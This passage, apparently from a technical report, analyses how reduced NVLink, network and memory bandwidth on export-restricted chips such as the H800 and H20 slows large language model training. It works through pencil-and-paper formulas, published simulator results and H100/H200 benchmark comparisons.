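Without overlap between arithmetic and transfers, a layer takes 1.42 units of time on the H100 and 1.94 on the H800, where one unit is the time for the arithmetic. The slowdown is 1.94 ÷ 1.42 − 1, or about 37%. The arithmetic takes longer than the transfers on both chips, so with perfect overlap a layer takes one unit on either chip and the slowdown is zero.

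The number of tokens cancels out because both times grow in proportion to it. A wider model therefore helps, but a larger batch doesn't, although it would with data parallelism. How To Scale Your Model finds a similar result for one matrix multiplication split over two of Google's TPU chips, where the threshold depends on a dimension of the matrices and not on the batch size.

| Case | Ratio on H100 | Ratio on H800 | Slowdown, no overlap | Slowdown, perfect overlap | Break-even bandwidth (GB/s) |
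|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 8,192, 8 chips | 0.42 | 0.94 | 37% | 0% | 188 |
| h = 16,384, 8 chips | 0.21 | 0.47 | 22% | 0% | 94 |
| h = 8,192, arithmetic at 60% of peak | 0.25 | 0.56 | 25% | 0% | 113 |
| h = 8,192, split over 4 chips | 0.18 | 0.40 | 19% | 0% | 80 |
| h = 8,192, FP8 arithmetic, 2-byte transfers | 0.83 | 1.88 | 57% | 88% | 376 |

Doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the bytes, so the slowdown falls from 37% to 22%. Slower arithmetic also reduces the slowdown, to 25% at 60% of peak, because the wait for data is then a smaller part of the total. The analyst should therefore use the rate the chip reaches during matrix multiplication, which How To Scale Your Model puts at 80–85% of peak for an H100. MFU is the wrong figure because it already includes the time spent waiting for transfers.

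In the fourth row, each chip does twice as much arithmetic per token as in an eight-way split and sends slightly less data. The ratio is proportional to t − 1, so the slowdown is only 7% with a two-way split. Engineers can avoid much of the penalty by using less tensor parallelism, as long as the model still fits in memory.

In the first row's case, the A800's slowdown relative to the A100 without overlap is only 8%, because arithmetic is much slower on both chips.

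### Why the penalty has a threshold

Setting the two times equal gives the break-even bandwidth, above which the arithmetic is long enough to cover the transfers:

break-even bandwidth = 14F/(9h)

For h = 8,192, this threshold is 188 GB/s. With perfect overlap, a cut from 450 to 200 GB/s would not slow the layer, because the arithmetic would still take longer than the communication. A further cut to 100 GB/s would make the layer take 1.88 times as long. Below the threshold, each halving of bandwidth doubles the time.

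The H800's nominal 200 GB/s is only 6% above that threshold, so a small change in the assumptions can put it below, as the FP8 row of the table shows. 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, so the threshold doubles to 376 GB/s if activations are still sent at two bytes each. The H100 can still hide all its transfers because its bandwidth is above the new threshold, but the H800 no longer can, so the slowdown is larger with perfect overlap than with no overlap. Sending the activations at one byte each would bring the threshold back to 188 GB/s.

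Real runs usually overlap some of their communication with arithmetic, and their slowdown can be higher than with either no overlap or full overlap. Suppose that in the first case of the table, transfers can run alongside 42% of the arithmetic on either chip. The H100 then hides all its communication and takes 1 unit of time. The H800 hides the same amount but still waits for 0.94 − 0.42 = 0.52 units, so it is 52% slower. The slowdown is 43% if only 20% of the arithmetic can overlap, 34% at 60%, and 14% at 80%. A moderate amount of overlap can widen the gap because it removes all the waiting on the faster link but only part of it on the slower one.

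Newer chips are closer to the break-even bandwidth even without restrictions. According to Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025), BF16 arithmetic became 7.2 times as fast between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, while NVLink became 3 times as fast and the connections between servers only twice as fast. At a fixed model width, break-even bandwidth rises in proportion to arithmetic speed, so the same percentage cut to NVLink would slow training more on a B200 than on an A100.

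Larger clusters have a similar effect, because spreading a model over more chips reduces each chip's arithmetic faster than its traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that data movement begins to reduce utilization significantly in three-month runs on H100-era hardware above about 10²⁸ operations. A cluster with slower links would reach that point with a smaller run.

### Fully sharded data parallelism

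Many developers avoid tensor parallelism by using fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which divides the weights, gradients and optimizer data among the replicas. During a forward pass, each chip receives nearly the entire model, regardless of how many tokens it processes. Memory limits how many tokens it can process at once, so free memory and bandwidth together determine how much of the transfer time can overlap with arithmetic.

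Wang and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on MFU:

MFU ≤ (2 + s/3h) × 3/(4LhQ²) × (bandwidth × free memory ÷ peak arithmetic rate)

Here s is the text length in tokens, L the number of layers and Q the bytes per number. Free memory is the chip's memory minus its share of the weights, gradients and optimizer data.

The derivation requires that collecting the weights take no longer than the forward pass. Collecting the weights of a model with P parameters takes PQ/B seconds. The forward pass does (2 + s/3h) × P operations per token, where the s/3h term accounts for attention. If the chip keeps only each layer's output and recomputes the rest, each token takes up LhQ bytes, so the number of tokens that fit is the free memory divided by LhQ. Together, these set an upper limit on the share of peak performance that the hardware can reach. Multiplying by 3/4 then excludes the recomputed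 forward pass.

The formula multiplies bandwidth by free memory, so doubling the free memory can make up for halving the bandwidth. A result above 100% means the weights can arrive in time even at peak arithmetic speed.

A real run can achieve far less than the bound. Wang and colleagues measured an MFU of 17% for a 175-billion-parameter model on 512 A100s, each with 40 gigabytes of memory and 200 gigabits per second (25 GB/s) of network bandwidth. For the same hardware, with the 10 gigabytes per chip that they reserve for the system, the formula gives a little over 60%. That result requires more than 10,000 tokens to fit on each chip, while the actual run processed 3,072.

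In another respect the formula is too strict, because it requires the weights to arrive within the forward pass. The backward pass, including recomputation, has three times as much arithmetic and can hide a longer transfer. A low result means that some communication will be exposed, but a run can therefore still exceed the bound. The same paper's formula for maximum throughput implies a limit on MFU twice as high.

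The right bandwidth for the formula can also depend on the links inside each server. Chips in one server can share incoming data, so an exchange among all chips in a cluster can use all the server's network cards together. In the model of Subramanian and colleagues, the exchange then runs at the combined rate of the cards or the rate of the scale-up link that passes the data on, whichever is slower. Eight cards of 50 GB/s provide 400 GB/s. An H100 server can use all of it, because its NVLink carries 450 GB/s, but an H800 server's NVLink limits it to 200 GB/s. The NVLink cut can therefore halve the speed of an exchange between servers even though the network cards are identical.

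Whether this slows training depends on the number of tokens per chip. Leaving out attention, the forward pass does two operations per parameter per token, and each parameter arrives as two bytes. The transfer can finish during the arithmetic if each chip processes at least F/B tokens at a time, which is about 2,500 tokens on an H100 and 4,900 on an H800 at peak arithmetic speed. At 4,096 tokens per chip, the transfer slows the H800 but not the H100, and at 8,192 it slows neither. A larger batch can remove the penalty, but beyond what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the critical batch size, adding tokens to each step does little to reduce the number of steps a run needs.

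### What the calculation omits

The worked example uses nominal bandwidth. 邱 (2026), in *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall*, measured 366 GB/s for large all-reduces on four chips of an H100 server, which is 81% of the nominal 450. The H800's achievable 160 GB/s is 80% of its nominal rate. Using these achieved bandwidths with peak arithmetic raises the slowdown without overlap from 37% to 44%. If arithmetic also runs at 80% of peak, the slowdown returns to 37%, because all the rates fall by about the same proportion. An analyst should therefore use nominal figures for both arithmetic and bandwidth or achieved figures for both.

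Every transfer also has a latency, a fixed delay before data starts to arrive. In Subramanian and colleagues' formula, this delay grows with the number of chips taking part and doesn't depend on the number of bytes. Latency hardly matters for large messages. With h = 8,192 and 8,192 tokens at a time, each chip receives 235 megabytes in one all-reduce, which takes 0.5 milliseconds on an H100 and 1.2 on an H800. With 512 tokens, the times are 33 and 73 microseconds. A latency of, say, 20 microseconds would raise them to 53 and 93, so the H800's transfer would take 1.8 times as long as the H100's instead of 2.25 times. Ignoring latency makes both chips look too fast and tends to overstate the relative difference between them when messages are small.

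Small messages also make overlap harder. Engineers can hide a tensor-parallel transfer by cutting it into pieces and sending each one as soon as it is ready. But Hazy Research points out that standard communication libraries such as Nvidia's NCCL are built for large, contiguous blocks of data and perform badly on these small transfers. Good overlap may therefore require custom software, and the calculation cannot predict whether a developer will have it.

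Even when communication fully overlaps with computation, it uses processor blocks that could otherwise do arithmetic. If 20 of an H800's 132 blocks handle communication throughout a step, the remaining 112 need 18% longer to do the same arithmetic. How much of this counts as slowdown depends on how the H100 used for comparison is assumed to run. An H100 running the same software would lose a similar share, so the loss would largely cancel out. If the H100 could use fewer blocks for communication, the difference would be a real penalty, even though neither chip is ever idle.

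The worked example also leaves out attention between tokens, which adds about 8% to the arithmetic at a text length of 8,192 tokens and h = 8,192. It assumes the chip's memory always delivers data in time and no two transfers compete for the same link. Simulators can model these delays and conflicts in more detail.

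## Simulating training on slower interconnects

Some published simulations predict that halving bandwidth causes almost no slowdown, while one predicts that training takes about twice as long. Most of the difference comes from which jobs and chips the researchers simulated, so an analyst needs to check those settings before using a result.

A simulator does the same arithmetic as the pencil-and-paper method, but for a whole training step. It can include pipeline idle time, memory limits and several kinds of parallelism that share the same links. It also lets an analyst change one bandwidth and nothing else, which is hard with real clusters.

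### Searches and replays

Some tools take a description of the model and the cluster, calculate the step time for every possible way of dividing the work among the chips, and pick the fastest. The best known is Calculon, an open-source program that Mikhail Isaev and colleagues published in 2023. It counts the operations and bytes in each part of the model and converts them to time, assuming lower efficiency for small matrices and small transfers. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) gives Calculon's error as within 10% for models of 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters on Selene, a supercomputer built from A100s.

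Subramanian and colleagues built on Calculon. Their search program lists every way to factor the number of chips into tensor, pipeline and data groups, drops the layouts that don't divide the model evenly or don't fit in memory, and calculates the step time of the rest. It also tries every way of placing the groups on the fast links. The team says Calculon leaves out this placement and the effect of the scale-up link on traffic between servers.

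The other family of simulators replays a recorded run. The recording shows how long each calculation took, which data moved, and what had to finish before each operation could start. The simulator keeps the order of events and the calculation times, but works out new transfer times for a different bandwidth. The recording therefore already includes the effects of slow software and imperfect overlap. The drawback is that the simulator keeps the schedule engineers chose for the original network, even when they would have chosen a different one for a slower network.

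A search and a replay both hold the model and the batch fixed. A replay also holds the layout fixed, while a search assumes that engineers find the best one.

### Scale-up bandwidth in a mixture-of-experts model

Tithi's team, mostly at Intel, extended Calculon to mixture-of-experts models. Their main example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts per layer, two of which process each token. It is based on outside estimates of GPT-4, whose design OpenAI has not published. Each training step processes 1,024 texts of 32,768 tokens each. The simulated cluster has 8,192 GPUs in groups of 64 or 128, with fast links inside each group and 200 GB/s per GPU between groups.

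Doubling the one-way scale-up bandwidth from 450 to 900 GB/s raised throughput by a factor of 1.4 with groups of 64 and 1.6 with groups of 128. Halving the bandwidth from 900 GB/s would therefore make the same training take 40% or 60% longer. The team plots throughput for both group sizes relative to groups of 64 at 450 GB/s, so some of the 1.6 may come from the larger group. Further increases helped less. With groups of 128, an eightfold increase to 3,600 GB/s raised throughput by a factor of 2.62.

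Group size matters because of the traffic between experts. A group of 128 can keep all of it on the fast scale-up links, but with groups of 64 some of it crosses the scale-out network, where faster scale-up links don't help. Consistent with this explanation, a faster scale-out network raised simulated throughput by up to 36% with groups of 64, but only about 1% with groups of 128.

These percentages don't apply directly to the H100 and H800, because Tithi and colleagues assume a future GPU that does 9,200 trillion FP8 operations per second, more than four times as many as an H100. At 450 GB/s, it can do about 20,400 FP8 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, compared with 4,400 for the H100 and 9,900 for the H800. Even at 900 GB/s, the simulated GPU has slightly less bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the H800 does.

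To reproduce the H800's restriction on this future GPU, an analyst would compare about 2,090 GB/s with 930 GB/s. Cutting bandwidth from 3,600 to 900 GB/s causes a slowdown by a factor of 2.62 ÷ 1.6 = 1.64, so the slowdown from the smaller cut should be well under 64%. This is only a rough guide because a Hopper server joins eight chips rather than 128, so more of the expert traffic would use the scale-out network and the NVLink cut would matter less.

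The simulations also assume that large matrix operations run at 99% of peak speed, while a real H100 reaches 80–85%. This probably overstates the link's importance. The team tested the extended tool on Mistral's models with 64 H100s and found an error below 10%. Those H100s were in servers of eight, so the test provides little evidence about the tool's accuracy for groups of 64 or 128.

### Scale-out bandwidth and cluster size

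*RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the network between servers. It builds a list of operations for each GPU from a description of the model, then runs these lists on the simulated network. Each link has a queue, so transfers that need the same link at the same time delay one another. Most of the simpler tools leave out this congestion.

The team compared the tool with 124 published measurements on A100s and H100s, 31 of which they had used to calibrate it. The mean error was 10.0%. For training alone, it was 9.9% for dense models on A100s, 13.2% for fully sharded training on H100s and 6.7% for mixture-of-experts models. The network part's results were within 8% of those from ns-3, a much slower simulator that follows individual packets.

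They then simulated training Llama 3.1 405B on clusters of 128 to 4,096 GPUs. One network gave each server 400 GB/s, or 50 GB/s per GPU, and the other gave half as much. They simulated 1,121 combinations of layout and network and compared the best layouts at each cluster size. Up to 2,048 GPUs, training times on the two networks were indistinguishable. At 4,096, training took 1.64 times as long on the slower network. Layouts with many data-parallel replicas and few pipeline stages were the first to slow down.

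The jump occurs because the batch is fixed at 64 texts of about 33,000 tokens each, or roughly 2.1 million tokens in total. That gives each GPU about 1,000 tokens at 2,048 GPUs but only about 500 at 4,096, apparently too few to hide the transfers on the slower network. DeepSeek-V3's batch was about 31,000 tokens per chip. With a batch that large, the jump would probably come at a much larger cluster, so the lack of a penalty below 2,048 GPUs is not a general rule.

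Karfakis's team describe the faster network as H100-class but simulate A100 GPUs. H100s calculate about three times as fast, so with them the slower network could start to delay training at a smaller cluster size.

Intel's simulations show a similar dependence on cluster size. For the 1.8-trillion-parameter model, an eightfold difference in scale-out bandwidth had little effect on performance up to 4,096 GPUs. On larger clusters, more of the communication had to leave the fast groups, and the difference in performance grew to about 30%.

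### Replaying two recorded runs

*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of training runs instead. The group, from ETH Zurich, Microsoft and other institutions, recorded Llama 70B training on 128 GPUs of the Swiss supercomputer Alps. They also recorded Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from xAI, on 4,096 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. The Grok-1 recording takes up more than two terabytes.

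Replaying billions of operations at many bandwidths would take too long, so the program calculates how long each distinct kind of group transfer takes only once, as a function of bandwidth. One step of the smaller Llama 8B contains 202 group transfers per GPU, but only 15 distinct kinds. The program puts the results back into the recorded order and finds the critical path, the chain of dependent operations that sets the length of the step. As bandwidth falls, the critical path can switch from mostly arithmetic to mostly transfers, and further reductions then lengthen the step quickly.

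Llama 70B's training speed depended heavily on bandwidth below 200 gigabits per second (25 GB/s) per GPU, the native speed of its network. Going from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the time per step, so nearly all of the step at the lower speed must have been spent waiting for transfers. Above 800 gigabits per second, more bandwidth shortened the step only slightly. Bandwidth had almost no effect on Grok-1's training speed, because calculation took up most of its step.

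Bonato and colleagues report that Llama's training step takes nearly 30 times as long at 20 gigabits per second as at the baseline, which they give as the native 200 gigabits per second. But in this kind of simulation, cutting bandwidth tenfold can make a step at most ten times as long, even if the step consists entirely of transfers. Either the comparison is with a faster network or the number is wrong. Readers can quickly check any simulated slowdown by comparing it with the bandwidth ratio.

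The replays predicted Grok-1's measured step times with a mean error of about 9% on clusters of different sizes, and were within 10% at 4,096 GPUs. However, all the hardware measurements were taken at each network's native speed, so they support the starting point of the bandwidth curves but not their shape. The other simulations have much the same weakness, because they were validated on existing clusters rather than on one cluster at several bandwidths.

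Grok-1's result may also partly reflect the software. A replay keeps the recorded gaps between transfers, whatever caused them. Slow software lengthens those gaps, which makes the network look less important. Faster software on the same chips could make the same model more sensitive to bandwidth.

### When the largest runs reach the limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked how large a training run can become before data movement lowers utilization. Their simulator calculates a suitable model and batch size from the run's total arithmetic, then searches for the smallest cluster that can finish the run in three months. They set the limit at the point where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

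Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations for dense models on H100s and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. A dense run at the limit would need at least 2.6 million H100s, even at peak speed. If every pair of chips could communicate at NVLink speed, the dense limit would rise to 4 × 10²⁹.

A forecast from late 2024 had the largest runs growing 4.2 times per year and reaching 10²⁸ operations in about three years. On that trend, the largest runs in December 2026 would use 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly an eighth of the dense limit. This projection is hard to check because leading developers rarely publish the necessary figures. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit matters little for runs of that size.

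The paper's simplified formula shows how much a slower network would lower this limit. In the formula, a server stays busy only if its square piece of each weight matrix has sides of a minimum length, which is proportional to arithmetic speed divided by network bandwidth. Halving the bandwidth doubles that length and quadruples the area of the piece, so only a quarter as many servers can share a matrix. The largest model that a cluster can train efficiently in three months then has a quarter as many parameters. Since the amount of training data grows with the model, the run has only a sixteenth as much arithmetic:

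2 × 10²⁸ ÷ 16 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

That is below the projected size of today's largest runs, so by this estimate a leading developer with half the network bandwidth would already be losing utilization. The rule doesn't extend to large increases in bandwidth. Giving all chips NVLink speed raises bandwidth ninefold but the limit only about 20-fold, because latency becomes the bottleneck.

Still, this is weak evidence about any particular run. The result assumes that the largest useful batch grows with the one-sixth power of the number of operations in the run. With an exponent of about one-third, which DeepSeek found in earlier work, the limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations, a far larger change than the difference between NVLink and InfiniBand makes.

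### Why the results differ

The table shows the predicted effect of halving bandwidth in the three studies that simulated particular models. Bandwidths are one-way, per GPU.

| Study | Job | Change (GB/s) | Slowdown | Layout re-optimized | Congestion included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tithi and colleagues | 1.8-trillion-parameter mixture of experts, 8,192 future GPUs | Scale-up, 900 to 450 | 40–60% | Yes | No |
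| Karfakis and colleagues | Llama 405B, up to 2,048 A100s | Scale-out, 50 to 25 | About 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Karfakis and colleagues | Llama 405B, 4,096 A100s | Scale-out, 50 to 25 | 64% | Yes | Yes |
| Bonato and colleagues | Llama 70B, 128 GH200s | Scale-out, 25 to 12.5 | About 100% | No | No |
| Bonato and colleagues | Grok-1, 4,096 GB200 GPUs | Scale-out, 100 to 50 | About 0% | No | No |

Surprisingly, Llama 70B on 128 GPUs is much more sensitive than Llama 405B on 2,048. Arithmetic speed probably explains a good part of the difference. The GPU in a GH200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has 25 GB/s of network bandwidth on Alps, so it can do about 40,000 BF16 operations per byte sent. The A100s in the other simulation can do about 12,500 on the slower network and 6,200 on the faster one. Even before any cut, Alps therefore has much less bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the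 A100 cluster has after its cut.

Batch size could account for much of the rest, but Bonato's team don't give the batch size of the Llama recording. Engineers often use small batches for short test runs, which leaves less computation to overlap with the exchange of gradients between replicas. A developer with a larger batch might see a much smaller slowdown on the same machine.

The effect of bandwidth also depends on the model's architecture. In Intel's simulations, an eightfold increase in scale-up bandwidth multiplied the throughput of the dense GPT-3 by 1.59 and that of the mixture-of-experts model by 2.62. On an H100-like cluster with eight-GPU servers, exposed communication averaged 6.6% of the time for GPT-3 and 78% for the mixture-of-experts model. The 78% may not be typical of such models, since DeepSeek-V3 reached an MFU of about 39% on H800s, which would be impossible if its chips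 had spent 78% of the time waiting.

Increasing cluster size can have opposite effects, depending on whether the workload grows too. Karfakis's team add GPUs while keeping the model and batch the same, so each GPU has less computation to overlap with its data transfers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let the model grow with the cluster, which is one reason their limit is at millions of GPUs. They also make optimistic assumptions, such as that GPUs never fail.

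Simulating a fixed layout usually overstates the slowdown that would remain after engineers retuned it. Karfakis's team simulated Llama 70B on 96 A100s, slowing down one link at a time. Removing 25% of a link's bandwidth caused an average slowdown of at most 1.8% in any of six layouts, while removing 75% caused up to 34.8%. With the larger cut, the layout that was fastest at full bandwidth became 4.9% slower than one with less tensor parallelism and more pipeline stages.

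Simulations that leave out congestion usually underestimate how much a restricted network slows training. Bonato's team describe their step times as lower bounds because they leave it out, and cite measurements of congestion on other supercomputers. On Leonardo, in Italy, it cut bandwidth from 395 to 210 gigabits per second in the worst case, while on Alps bandwidth didn't fall at all. A fast network may have enough spare capacity to absorb such a loss without delaying the training step. A restricted network has less, so congestion tends to delay it more.

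These two errors don't reliably cancel, because one depends on how good the original layout was and the other depends on how busy the network is.

### Running a sweep

The safest starting point is a measured run of a similar model on the unrestricted chip, because specifications don't show slowdowns under sustained load or speed differences between software versions. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the chipmaker AMD that needs little hardware for such measurements. It measures the model's calculations on one to eight GPUs, then computes the pipeline schedule and communication for the full cluster. Its throughput estimate for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs was 4.7% off, and its errors in other tests stayed within about 10%.

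The analyst should match the simulation to both the total step time and the exposed communication time, which a profiler can record, because simulations with the same step time can predict different slowdowns. Suppose a measured step takes 10 seconds, with no overlap between arithmetic and transfers. A simulator could reproduce this with 9 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of transfers, or with 7 and 3. Halving the bandwidth would then give a slowdown of 10% in the first case and 30% in the second.

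The transfers that the tool models are also worth checking. When Karfakis's team tested another program, llm-analysis, its mean error was 68.2%. The program modeled GPUs as collecting weights from one another before each layer, but in the real runs every replica already had its own copy. Removing these transfers reduced the error to 15.8%. In a bandwidth comparison, they would also have inflated the estimated slowdown from lower bandwidth.

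After calibration, the analyst varies one bandwidth and leaves the model, batch, text length, number format, latency and number of chips unchanged. To simulate the H800, the analyst lowers one-way NVLink bandwidth from 450 to 200 GB/s, and also tests some values in between and some below 200 to show how close the result is to a threshold. If the tool treats traffic between servers separately, it also has to account for the NVLink limit on that traffic.

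At each bandwidth, the analyst should calculate two step times: one for the layout that was best on the unrestricted chip, and one for the layout that is best at the new bandwidth. A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose 64 chips share one copy of a dense model with a hidden width of 8,192. The engineers can choose 8-way tensor parallelism with 8 pipeline stages, 4-way with 16, or 2-way with 32. With 24 microbatches and no overlap:

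step time = (1 + communication time ÷ computation time) × (24 + stages − 1) ÷ 24

Here 1 stands for the time the arithmetic alone takes. The ratio of communication to computation comes from the tensor-parallel formula used in the pencil-and-paper estimate.

| One-way NVLink (GB/s) | 8-way, 8 stages | 4-way, 16 stages | 2-way, 32 stages | Slowdown, original layout | Slowdown, best layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
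| 450 | 1.83 | 1.92 | 2.43 | – | – |
| 300 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 15% | 13% |
| 200 | 2.50 | 2.28 | 2.60 | 37% | 24% |
| 100 | 3.72 | 2.93 | 2.91 | 103% | 59% |

At the H800's bandwidth, changing the parallelism layout removes about a third of the slowdown. Using less tensor parallelism reduces traffic, but the extra pipeline stages add idle time, so a sizable slowdown remains. The gap between the slowdowns with the original and changed layouts widens as bandwidth falls.

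The published estimate should include both curves. The curve for the original layout estimates the unadapted penalty. The curve for the best layout gives a first estimate of the residual penalty, but it excludes gains from new communication software or changes to the model.

Engineers may also fail to find the best layout. In one of Intel's comparisons, throughput varied by up to 80% among the 5,000 best configurations on a network with fast and slow links, but by only 5% on a hypothetical network whose links were all equally fast. For the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8×22B, Raina and colleagues report that their tool found a configuration with 27% more throughput than AMD's published reference. That gain is about as large as the simulated H800 penalty in the example, so an analyst should search for the best layout on the unrestricted chip as thoroughly as on the restricted one.

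## Estimating the penalty of limited memory bandwidth

Slower memory lengthens part of each training step, no matter how engineers divide the model among chips. The size of that part depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte moved to or from its memory.

The roofline model turns arithmetic intensity into an upper limit on speed. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give it in this form:

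attainable operations per second = the smaller of peak arithmetic rate and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The model assumes that the chip fetches its next data while it calculates on the last. The two limits are equal at a threshold intensity, which is peak arithmetic divided by memory bandwidth:

H100: 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295 operations per byte

H20: 148 ÷ 4.0 = 37 operations per byte

An operation below the threshold is limited by memory bandwidth, so halving the bandwidth doubles its time. A modest cut in bandwidth doesn't slow operations above the threshold, because they are limited by arithmetic. The H20's threshold is so low that its memory bandwidth would rarely slow training.

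### Which operations memory limits

Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn operations. If each matrix moves to or from memory only once, at two bytes per number, then:

arithmetic intensity = mkn ÷ (mk + kn + mn)

*MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) lists matrix shapes from Meta's training of Llama 70B. By this formula, their intensities range from about 860 to 3,100. The lowest is nearly three times the H100's threshold, so that matrix product would stay arithmetic-limited until bandwidth fell to about 1.15 TB/s. Consistent with this, the H100 and the H200 both reached roughly 720 TFLOPS in BF16 and about 1,280 in FP8 on these shapes in the benchmark, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

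Mixture-of-experts models have less margin before memory bandwidth limits them, because each expert sees only some of the tokens. An expert matrix of 7,168 by 2,048, the size in DeepSeek-V3, reaches about 390 operations per byte if the expert receives 512 tokens at a time, but about 120 if it receives 128.

The rest of a training step has much lower intensity. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) classifies normalization and element-wise operations, such as adding two sets of activations, as generally memory-limited. The table's estimates assume 16-bit activations and, for attention, a head size of 128 and a text of 8,192 tokens.

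| Operation | Operations per byte | Limit on the H100 | Limit on the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products, Llama 70B shapes | 860–3,100 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |
| Attention, scores kept on the chip | Up to about 4,000 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |
| Attention, scores written to memory | About 64 | Memory | Arithmetic |
| Normalization | About 1 | Memory | Memory |
| Optimizer update | About 0.5 | Memory | Memory |
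| Adding two sets of activations | About 0.2 | Memory | Memory |

Attention appears twice because the limit that applies depends on the software. A simple program calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the scores to memory, reads them back to normalize them, writes them again and reads them once more. FlashAttention, the best-known alternative, works on small blocks of the score matrix and never writes the whole matrix to memory, but it does some extra arithmetic. Engineers also fuse low-intensity operations into one program, so the chip applies several of them to a value before writing it back. An estimate based on old or unfused software will overstate the effect of slower memory.

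The optimizer has very low arithmetic intensity but runs only once per step. If each of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips updates an equal share of the 671 billion parameters, and each parameter's update moves 30 bytes, the optimizer takes about 3 milliseconds of a 20-second step on an H800. Normalization and element-wise operations matter more because their memory traffic grows with the number of tokens.

### How a cap lengthens the step

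Suppose a step on an H100 takes 10 seconds: 7.5 for arithmetic-limited work, 1.5 for memory-limited work and 1 for exposed communication. Halving memory bandwidth adds 1.5 seconds, a slowdown of 15%. In general, while no other operation crosses the threshold:

slowdown = memory-limited share of the step × (old bandwidth ÷ new bandwidth − 1)

The share is a fraction of time, which an engineer can measure with a profiler. It would be almost zero as a fraction of operations, because nearly all the arithmetic is in the matrix products.

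A larger cut in bandwidth also slows some of those products. With a quarter of the H100's bandwidth, the threshold rises to about 1,180 operations per byte, so a product with an intensity of 860 takes 1.37 times as long. If such products took 1 of the 10 seconds, the slowdown would be 49% rather than the 45% the formula gives.

The same bandwidth cap slows training by a larger percentage when arithmetic is faster. If FP8 halved the 7.5 seconds of arithmetic and changed nothing else, the step would take 6.25 seconds and the memory-limited share would rise from 15% to 24%. Halving the bandwidth would then make the step take 24% longer. A memory-limited share measured in a BF16 run therefore underestimates the share in an FP8 run.

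### What H100 and H200 results show

The H200 is an H100 with faster memory and much more of it (141 gigabytes, compared with 80). Comparing the two chips is therefore an imperfect test of this formula, because extra capacity can speed up training by itself. It lets engineers use larger batches, split the model over fewer chips or recompute fewer activations.

Salvator reports in *Scaling to New Heights* that the H200 outperformed the H100 "by up to 47%" in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark of training time. That figure is for training a graph neural network, a model that learns from linked records, on one server. NVIDIA reports a smaller gain of 14% in the same round for fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 70B, which took eight H200s 24.7 minutes and eight H100s just over 28. In the next round, NVIDIA put the gain on that task at about 16%. Neither post gives an H200 result for pre-training.

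The H200 has 4.8 ÷ 3.35 = 1.43 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so faster memory alone can raise speed by at most 43%. The graph network's 47% speedup exceeds that limit, so capacity or some other difference must account for part of it.

The language-model task used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The backward pass can then skip computing gradients for the frozen weights, which removes about a third of the matrix arithmetic but little of the low-intensity work. LoRA should therefore be more sensitive to memory bandwidth than pre-training.

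*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the high-performance computing center in Erlangen, Germany, does include pre-training. It compares the H200 with an H100 version that has 94 GB of memory and 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, half the H200's. Both servers had four GPUs with the same peak arithmetic and NVLink speeds. The table shows how much longer the H100 took in these tests and in MLPerf. The last column gives the share of the H200's step time that would have to be memory-limited to explain the whole difference.

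| Task | H100 memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100 slowdown relative to H200 | Implied memory-limited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B pre-training | 2.4 | 13% | 13% |
| ViT-L/16, image classification | 2.4 | 17% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion v2, image generation | 2.4 | 32% | 32% |
| ResNet-50, image classification | 2.4 | 45% | 45% |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA, first round | 3.35 | 14% | 32% |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA, second round | 3.35 | 16% | 37% |
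| Graph neural network | 3.35 | 47% | 109% |

The 13% for Llama pre-training is the most useful figure here for estimating how a memory cap affects a dense language model. It comes from throughputs of 30,271 and 34,107 tokens per second. The paper labels these as per GPU, but they look like totals for the four-GPU server. At six operations per parameter, processing 30,271 tokens per second on one GPU would take about 1,450 TFLOPS, well above an H100's BF16 peak. The ratio between the chips is the same either way.

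Memory capacity also affects this comparison, because the team used the largest stable batch on each chip. To isolate the effect of bandwidth, a tester should run the H200 with the batch, layout and recomputation settings that fit in the H100's smaller memory. A second run with settings tuned for the H200's full memory would show the gain from capacity.

Under a tight power limit, the chip with more memory bandwidth can be the slower one. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, measured the H100 and H200 under power limits of 200 to 700 watts. When a program mostly streamed data, the H200's memory drew about 220 watts and the H100's about 125. Under the same limit, the H200 therefore has less power left for its arithmetic units and runs them at a lower clock speed, so the H100 was slightly faster at large matrix products. In the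 Llama pre-training test, the H100 was 12% faster than the H200 at 400 watts but slower at 700.

A chip with capped memory bandwidth may gain some arithmetic speed this way, so an estimate of time-to-train should include the effect. But the effect depends on the type of memory and the power limit, and a roofline calculation with fixed peaks leaves it out.

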